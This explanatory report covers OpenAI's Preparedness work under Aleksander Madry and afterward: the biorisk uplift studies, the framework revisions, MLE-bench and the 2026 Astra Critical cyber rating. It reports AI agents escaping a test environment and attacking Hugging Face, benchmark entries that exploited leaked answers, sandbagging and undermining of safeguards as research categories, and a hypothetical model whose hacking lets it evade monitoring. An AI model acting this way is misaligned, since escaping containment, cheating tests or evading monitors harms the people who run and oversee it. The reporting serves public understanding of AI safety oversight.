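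Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticized the scoring as well. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also saw a conflict of interest when companies pay for studies of their own products, though he recognized that outsiders usually can't get a version of the model without refusals.

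### From written answers to the laboratory

The experiment measured what people could write down, and OpenAI said that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon. Its researchers found that much of the dangerous material was already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism has been rare. They suspected that practical skill and access to a laboratory were greater obstacles, but testing that would require having people do laboratory work.

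Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. OpenAI didn't run the trial, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, helped fund it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to teach themselves five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The others had only the internet. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks.

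| | OpenAI, 2024 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 experts, 50 students | 153 novices |
| Work | Written answers in one session of up to five hours | Laboratory tasks in 39 sessions of four hours |
| AI | GPT-4 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Main result | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
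| Statistically significant? | Not after correction | No |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, which is too few to settle much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so AI could have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% without the trial detecting it.

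People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, which suggests a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. More people with AI also reached nearly every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

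The help from the models was often hard to use. The models frequently gave wrong answers in the task that depended most on exact genetic sequences, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people with AI thought less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is better evidence than the 2024 experiment about whether a beginner could do the work, but it didn't test experts, who seemed to gain most from GPT-4. Some parts of the work were also easier than they would be for an attacker, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, and that warning matters more now that much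 stronger models are in use.

There is newer evidence than OpenAI's on the written side of the problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that people weren't getting the best out of them. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's, which was a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale, but the "mild uplift" of January 2024 clearly no longer describes how much models can help a beginner with work done at a computer. Whether they would now help a beginner as much in a laboratory is still an open question.

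### Which parts were Madry's own?

Madry built the team and spoke for it publicly. In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), for a US Senate forum that December, he wrote that he wanted to move the debate about catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and forecasts. The framework and the GPT-4 experiment both follow that approach.

His share of the framework is harder to determine because the document lists no authors. Madry told Bloomberg that he and his team had worked out the details over a couple of months, with comments from colleagues, and that much of it put existing OpenAI practice into writing. In his talk he said that the whole company had helped to shape the part on governance, so the board's power to reverse decisions and the leadership's freedom to ignore the advisory group shouldn't be attributed to him personally. The general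 idea wasn't his either. The evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, had published an outline for such policies in September 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists found OpenAI's framework similar in structure to that outline.

The GPT-4 study has 13 authors, with Patwardhan listed first and Madry last. The last place usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work, which suggests that Madry oversaw the study and others did most of it. Gryphon Scientific supplied the tasks and scoring rules. Madry told Bloomberg, in an article reprinted by The Edge Singapore, that the study was one of several the team had under way. OpenAI still listed him as head of preparedness in May 2024, when it set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board, so the testing of GPT-4o that spring also took place while he was in charge. Other people ran the tests that followed his move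 in July and did the 2025 rewrite.

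## Why was he moved out of the post in July 2024, and what did he do next?

No public document explains why OpenAI moved Madry. The company said he was taking a bigger research job and that it was merging its safety work, while the first news reports described the move as a removal. By 2025 he had a leading role in a consulting service for OpenAI's largest customers. He also kept publishing on safety. One of those papers introduced a test of whether AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer, and AI developers still use the test.

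### Removal or bigger role?

OpenAI's leadership told employees about the move in the week before the news came out on 23 July 2024. The Information reported that Madry would have a "bigger role within the research organization" and focus on fundamental work in reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement told the outlet that the new job didn't appear nearly as prominent as the old one. CNBC wrote that OpenAI had "removed" him, but included the company's assurance that he would still work on core AI safety.

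The accounts all agree that Madry lost the preparedness post and got a job in reasoning research. They differ on whether this was a step up, and the only evidence on that is one anonymous person's impression and OpenAI's description of its own decision. Madry didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The reports also differ on who took over. The Information's source expected Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher on the team, to manage much of its work. Altman named two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng. Kaur and Biswas, in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, quoted him as writing that they were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". Both versions can be true if Candela and Weng were in charge and Patwardhan ran the team day to day. Obsolete later named only Candela as taking over that July. Kaur and Biswas also wrote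 that the two executives would take over "in the meanwhile", which sounds temporary, but the words they quoted from Altman don't suggest that he expected Madry back.

### The testing of GPT-4o

The Preparedness team had just had a difficult spring. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. According to the Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers had to fit the evaluations into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three anonymous sources said.

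A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a more favorable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". In the weeks before, the team had held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible, but it could only help if a week was long enough to find the problem.

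The Post published its report on 12 July, about a week before OpenAI moved Madry. No news outlet gave the report as the reason for the move, and it was at least as embarrassing for OpenAI's leaders, who had set the launch date, as it was for him.

### The senators' letter

Four Democratic U.S. senators and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with them, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, less than a week after the move. They cited recent news, including the Post's report on GPT-4o, and made twelve requests, with answers due by 13 August.

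The senators asked whether OpenAI would still give 20% of its computing resources to safety research, as it had promised, and how it planned to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House. They also asked whether outside experts could test its systems before release, and whether US government agencies could do the same with its next major model. Other questions covered theft of its models and contracts that could punish employees for speaking publicly.

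The move came before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it unless OpenAI knew the letter was coming. The senators didn't mention Madry, and the news about him came out only the next day. The letter is evidence of how closely Congress was watching OpenAI's safety work when the company changed the head of its main team for catastrophic risks without a public announcement. In August, two more Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent their own questions about whistleblowers and safety reviews, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

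### Demotion, promotion or merger?

The case for a demotion rests mainly on The Information's source. The lack of a public announcement is also consistent with a demotion, since companies usually like to announce promotions. However, the source was comparing how prominent the two jobs looked, which isn't evidence of why OpenAI made the change. If Madry was demoted, he may have resisted the rush to launch GPT-4o, or his superiors may have thought he had managed the tests badly, but none of the reports supports either explanation.

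There is some evidence against it. In late May, OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presented the committee as Altman's replacement for the safety team he had dismantled weeks earlier. Madry was a member, according to a copy of The Verge's report on the site TechYes. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen him if it had already lost confidence in him, though its view could have changed over the next two months. The Preparedness team's representative also told the Post that top executives fully supported the team.

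OpenAI's talk of a "bigger role" is more believable than it may have sounded at the time. In September 2024, less than two months after the move, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so Madry had moved to an area that mattered a great deal to the company. His own job there could still have been minor. Altman didn't name the "very important" project, and OpenAI didn't say whether Madry would lead a team.

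Altman said the move was meant to unify the safety work. Weng already headed safety at the company and sat on the new committee with Madry, so putting her in joint charge of preparedness did bring two safety groups closer together. The timing also makes sense, because the team's representative had just told the Post that it was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". But a merger doesn't explain why Madry was the one to leave, since OpenAI could have put him in charge of the combined work.

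More than one of these explanations may be right. OpenAI could have merged the teams, found that it had more leaders than it needed, and offered Madry a research job that it considered important but some colleagues saw as a step down. This fits all the public evidence, but it is a guess.

### From reasoning to paying customers

Little is public about what Madry did in reasoning research. By mid-2025 he was in a much more commercial role. LatestLY's *OpenAI Adopts Palantir-Like Strategy, Offers Customers Consulting-Like AI Services* (2025), which relays a report by The Information, described a team under Madry of "forward deployed engineers", who work directly with a customer and adapt OpenAI's models to the customer's needs. OpenAI had hired about a dozen of them in the preceding months, several from Palantir, a data-analytics company known for working this way.

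Customers had to spend at least $10 million, The Information reported. For that money, OpenAI's engineers further trained models such as GPT-4o on a customer's data and built applications such as chatbots, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*. OpenAI also offered to have experts review and correct the models' answers.

Madry appears to have had a leading role in this business, probably a shared one. AiNews, in another summary of The Information's reporting, wrote that he led it only "in part". It described him as a researcher who worked on fitting language models to clients' objectives, and LatestLY called him simply a researcher, so his formal title remains unclear.

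He may also have led a research group called Strategic Deployment, though no source confirms this. OpenAI's *Deployed Researcher, Strategic Deployment* (2025), a job notice from April 2025, describes a team that deployed models in real, high-stakes settings and used the lessons to improve the next ones. Its guiding question was how close AI was to being able to transform the economy, and what was still missing. It is plausible that Madry led the team because this description resembles both the work with large customers and the economic questions that he reportedly wanted to pursue when he left OpenAI.

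Consulting grew quickly at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) appeared on 11 May 2026, ten days before Madry announced his exit. The new company, DeployCo, had the private equity firm TPG as its lead investor, and its other backers included the consultancies McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini. If DeployCo took over the work Madry had helped to lead, leaving could have been easier for him. However, no report links the two events, and their timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

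A colleague's farewell message in May 2026 listed Madry's interests as deep learning, enterprise and safety. He also co-signed work on reading models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. So OpenAI's statement that he would still do core safety work was at least partly accurate, though much of his time apparently went to customers.

### Can AI do a machine-learning engineer's job?

In October 2024, three months after the move, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for AI agents, which are language models that can run code and work through many steps without help. Madry is the last of its twelve authors. The others include Patwardhan and Weng, who had taken over work from him. The researchers were using a list of competitions from May 2024, so the project began while he was still head of preparedness. The paper is therefore not evidence that he chose to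 work on safety after the move, but he did stay with a preparedness project until it was finished.

The researchers wanted to know whether AI could speed up the development of AI. They proposed the test as a measure of model autonomy under the 2023 Preparedness Framework, which reserved its High rating for models that could do open-ended research.

They took the tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, left out those organized by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The subjects include the breakdown of COVID-19 vaccines and reading ancient scrolls. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution within two hours for 22 of the competitions, not counting the time needed to train the model. Another 38 would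 take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

An agent gets the description and the data, and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It has to train a separate model to make them, because a language model might remember the answers. It also isn't allowed to look up solutions online. The researchers had GPT-4o check the agents' logs for cheating, and used a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' code with up to 50 public solutions for each competition.

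A grading program then works out where the predictions would have placed among the human teams. The medals follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

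In a competition with 2,000 teams, gold medals go down to 14th place, silver to 100th and bronze to 200th, so an agent whose predictions would have come 150th wins bronze. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. This is a demanding measure, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions when the paper came out.

### The results in 2024

The best system was o1-preview, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. GPT-4o managed 8.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 3.0%. All four ran inside AIDE, a program designed for Kaggle that keeps prompting the model to improve its best solutions until time runs out. The choice of such a program, called a scaffold, mattered as much as the choice of model. With two general-purpose scaffolds, GPT-4o won medals in only 4.4% and 0.8% of competitions, probably in part because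 it tended to end its runs early, sometimes within minutes.

The agents made some basic mistakes. They often submitted invalid files even though they had a tool for checking them, and they started jobs that overloaded the computer's memory. A second graphics chip made no clear difference to GPT-4o, and in the logs the researchers read, GPT-4o never seemed to use it.

More attempts helped a lot. If an agent wins a medal in $c$ of $n$ runs of a competition, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those runs includes at least one medal is

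$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one medal in 16 runs, this comes to about 6% for a single attempt and 50% for eight. Averaged over all 75 competitions, o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. This measure is lenient, since it counts a success if any of the eight attempts would have won a medal, while a real competitor has to know which solution to submit. Still, the results suggested that scores could rise substantially without better models.

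The competitions are public, so models may have seen solutions during training. To check for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognize. GPT-4o scored 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They also found no link between how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with a competition and how well GPT-4o did in it. Both results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but later models have had more opportunity to learn from the same public material.

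### Where scores stand in 2026

Scores on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* rose quickly, according to the public leaderboard on its project page. By February 2026, two systems built mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 61.3%. Disarray, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored 77.8%, but the leaderboard marks it as having used known leaks of the test answers.

OpenAI lists four competitions with such leaks. In one, which involves predicting whether strangers will answer a request for free pizza, a column in the data reveals the outcome. If the list is complete, Disarray would still have scored above 72% without these competitions, since four competitions account for at most 5.3 percentage points. OpenAI has delayed the fixes to avoid invalidating existing entries and plans to release them together in a second version.

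Three results from August 2026 are well above 61.3%. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that won medals in 70.2% of the competitions within the usual 24 hours. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for the team's own system. The team also tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, and it reached 73.3%.

| Date | System | Main model | Competitions with a medal |
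|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | Not given here | 70.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% |
| August 2026 | Praxist | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0% |

The last two figures aren't fully comparable with the others. Li and colleagues ran each system through the benchmark only once, on much more powerful chips than the standard setup uses, and allowed up to eight experiments at a time. In each competition, they also reported Praxist's highest-scoring attempt that passed their checks for cheating, so the 80.0% is more like a best-of-many result than like the single submissions of 2024.

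Claude Code's score of 73.3% may be the most striking of the three from August, because it is a general-purpose tool and in 2024 the better of the two general-purpose scaffolds got GPT-4o to only 4.4%. The score also counts five competitions as failures because they had no accepted score after a check for serious cheating. But Claude Code's recorded cost for the 75 competitions was $38,370, compared with $3,054 for Praxist.

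Medals are a crude way to compare systems this close together. Praxist won five more than Claude Code, but Claude Code had the better raw score in 36 of the 70 competitions where both had a score, and Praxist in 33. *MLE-World* (2026) gives an extreme example, a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs where 150 human teams had a perfect score of 1. An agent that scores 0.99996 there beats most of the teams but wins no medal. *MLE-World* favors ranking agents by their average position among the human teams. This problem with medals is a good reason to ignore small gaps between systems, but it can't explain a rise from 17% to more than 70%.

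Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. They warned that such models might improve AI faster than people could understand the effects. Agents now solve a large fraction of the benchmark. But every competition in it comes with a clear problem, tidy data and a fixed measure of success, and the researchers acknowledged that real AI research often has none of these. A model that needed people to decide what was worth working on could win all 75 medals and still fall short of the framework's High level for autonomy.

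## Who took over preparedness, and how did the rules change?

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran preparedness for about eight months after Madry. The post then had no publicly named holder until February 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework to use fewer categories and allow more room for judgment. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded under the new rules that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

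### The post after Madry

Candela at first shared the job with Lilian Weng, who left OpenAI in November 2024. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He described this as a return to hands-on work after many years in management, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that he would probably still be involved in preparedness in some way. Neither account suggests a quarrel, but OpenAI had again changed the head of its work on catastrophic risks without telling the public.

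OpenAI didn't name a successor. The spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, while separate teams handled capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson said she decided which safeguards were necessary, so she arguably held the most important part of Madry's old job without his title. OpenAI didn't publish the names of the group's other members. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and who was working on it.

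In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, and warned applicants that the job would be stressful. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. The search suggests that OpenAI wanted one person in charge again, after most of a year without one.

| Period | Who was in charge of preparedness |
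|---|---|
| October 2023 – July 2024 | Madry |
| July 2024 – about March 2025 | Candela, at first with Weng |
| About March 2025 – February 2026 | No publicly named head; Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group at the start of this period |
| From February 2026 | Scandinaro |
| August 2026 | Leaders for each risk, reporting to Saachi Jain, according to OpenAI |

### The framework of April 2025

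OpenAI published the second version of the framework on 15 April 2025, shortly after Obsolete contacted the company about Candela's exit. The timing may be a coincidence, since a document this detailed would take more than a day to write, and the spokesperson said Candela had worked closely on it.

OpenAI explained that its models had until then been too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. Reasoning models could also gain new abilities with less training than before, so the company was releasing models more often and wanted tests it could run quickly. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

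To get onto the main list, a danger now has to meet five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable and severe, it must be new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means catastrophic in OpenAI's sense, with the toll of deaths or grave injuries put in the thousands. "New" means that people couldn't have done the same thing with the tools of 2021. OpenAI decided that three "tracked categories" qualified, and it gave each of them two capability thresholds. In simplified form they are:

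| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal |
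| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant | Is a "superhuman" research scientist, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and stronger security while it develops one. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI hadn't worked out which safeguards would be enough for Critical models, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

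The speed test for self-improvement would give a late warning. It requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its reasoning model o1 to the next, o3, which would take only four weeks at that speed. In three months, the company would make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace before it knew it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. The "superhuman" research scientist is meant to be the early indicator, but the framework doesn't define "superhuman" any further.

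OpenAI put five other dangers into "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Three are sandbagging (a model doing worse in a test than it could), undermining safeguards, and acting for a long time without human direction. The fourth is a model's ability to survive and copy itself, which was part of "model autonomy" in 2023. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which are in this group because the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is largely classified and OpenAI can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

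### From test to decision

The 2025 framework introduced two internal documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. A release now goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that signals a possible threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
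3. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts.
4. For a model that has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which harm could come about, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

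The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, so he would have been overseeing his own decisions. By September 2024 he was no longer a member, Obsolete reported, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

The two reports replaced the 2023 system of scoring each model with and without safeguards. Under the old rules, a model that scored High had to come down to Medium when staff repeated the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed", so a model stays at High and the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. The change is sensible, because a model that refuses every dangerous question will score very low in a repeated test even if a determined person could easily get around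 the refusals. Studying each safeguard on its own is a better way to find such weaknesses. But OpenAI attached no number to the new standard, which is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whereas "Medium" had at least a loose definition.

Here is how the version that OpenAI published under Madry compares with its successor:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
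| Main categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, and at every doubling of effective compute | Before any release that might reach a threshold; during development if forecasts justify it |
| Version to test | The most dangerous version, for example with extra training for misuse | One with almost no refusals; extra training for misuse if, for example, OpenAI will release the weights |
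| Condition for release | Medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or below with safeguards | At Critical, none until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No comparable clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
| Publication | No commitment to publish scorecards | Results for major releases, with redactions where necessary |
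| Final decision | Chief executive or his designate; the board can reverse it | The same |

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, writing that they had played no part in how it carried out the work. It also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red teaming.

### If a rival goes first

The clause about competitors attracted attention because it lets OpenAI weaken its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

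The reasoning is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a competitor, OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm than they used to, while still getting in the way of legitimate users. This is reasonable when the competitor's model really does offer the same help. But every careful company could use the same argument, and they would all end up only a little stricter than the least careful one.

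The conditions may also cover less than they seem to, because even without the clause, the advisory group considers competitors' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a public notice for that. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra.

### Objections to the new version

The most heated argument was over persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the news that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed a society-wide response. It would handle the rest through its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying and through its investigations of influence operations.

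In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz granted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the Critical level of 2023, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. He also had OpenAI's o3 assess the company's argument, which it rated "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". A chatbot's opinion isn't worth much here, but the argument about the old threshold is strong. A ban on campaigning deals with what customers do with today's models, but a model of the kind OpenAI described in 2023 could also talk an employee into switching off a safeguard. The new version still covers some of this danger, since its research category for long-range autonomy includes "social engineering", or tricking people into giving access.

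Other critics thought OpenAI had left itself too much discretion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the standard for safeguards at High was "super vague". He thought the listed measures against misuse were reasonable but couldn't tell how much assurance would be enough, and he thought the security principles were too general to judge the level of security. The framework supports his criticism on security, because OpenAI listed practices such as encryption, outside audits and strict limits on staff access without specifying which attackers they should be able to keep out.

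Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to its earlier promise to test models after giving them extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. The 2025 version mentions such training only as an example of what to do when a model's weights will be public. That is the most obvious case for it, but Adler's criticism has merit because a thief who stole the weights could also retrain them.

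The harshest academic assessment is a paper by Coggins and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined what the policy requires, encourages or merely allows, and concluded that it calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and lets the chief executive release very dangerous systems. The second finding is a correct reading of the rules, except that the board can step in. But a company can rewrite any policy it adopted voluntarily, so perhaps no such policy could guarantee mitigation.

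OpenAI's conduct that spring gave the critics some support. The day before it published the new framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. It had released Deep Research, which it did call a frontier model, weeks before publishing the safety report on it. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't "very fair" and that OpenAI's practices were still rigorous.

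### The reorganization of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, seven weeks after Madry announced his departure, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the new structure. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

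Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research department has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both effects are plausible. The testers who had one week for GPT-4o in 2024 would have benefited from an earlier role, but their problem was that company leaders had already set the launch date, and placing safety staff in the research department does not remove that pressure. On paper, the reorganization did not change the framework's decision process, because the advisory group had always been a different body from the Preparedness team and already reported its recommendations to the company's leadership.

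### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, as part of "streamlining" before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. By then OpenAI was calling her its head of safety.

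Constantin noted in an update to the story that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But OpenAI disputes that this amounts to disbanding the team. The original article said that the work was continuing and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

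The disagreement may be largely about what counts as a team. People with different specialties who report to the same executive could be called a team or what is left of one. The arrangement sounds much like the one OpenAI described in April 2025, when it said several teams shared the work. It's hard to tell from outside how much of a separate team Scandinaro had rebuilt by July 2026. The spokesperson, as quoted, mentioned neither him nor any head of preparedness, so it is unclear whether that post still existed.

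Constantin's original article made a more substantial criticism, that no single team now oversaw all the risks together. That would matter because risks can combine. The framework gives the example of a model whose hacking skills let it get past the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. Jain and the advisory group could both track such combinations, but OpenAI hasn't shown whether they do.

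The timing made the report more damaging. Earlier in the summer, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment during a hacking test called ExploitGym, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI broke up its catastrophic-risk team within weeks of that incident.

### The first "Critical" model

On 7 August, after the alleged disbanding but before the first reports of it, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. None of its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the best at the time, had gone beyond High. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

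| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused work on it that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

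OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too. During the test, it also found two unreported flaws, known as zero-days, and used them in an attack.

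Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. The framework's Critical level requires such results in "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described only a few. OpenAI's conclusion still seems right, or at least properly cautious, because a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of the rating could have used the word "many" to delay it.

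### What the rating required

OpenAI first isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and improved the protection of its weights. Monitors had to read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, wherever Astra worked as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

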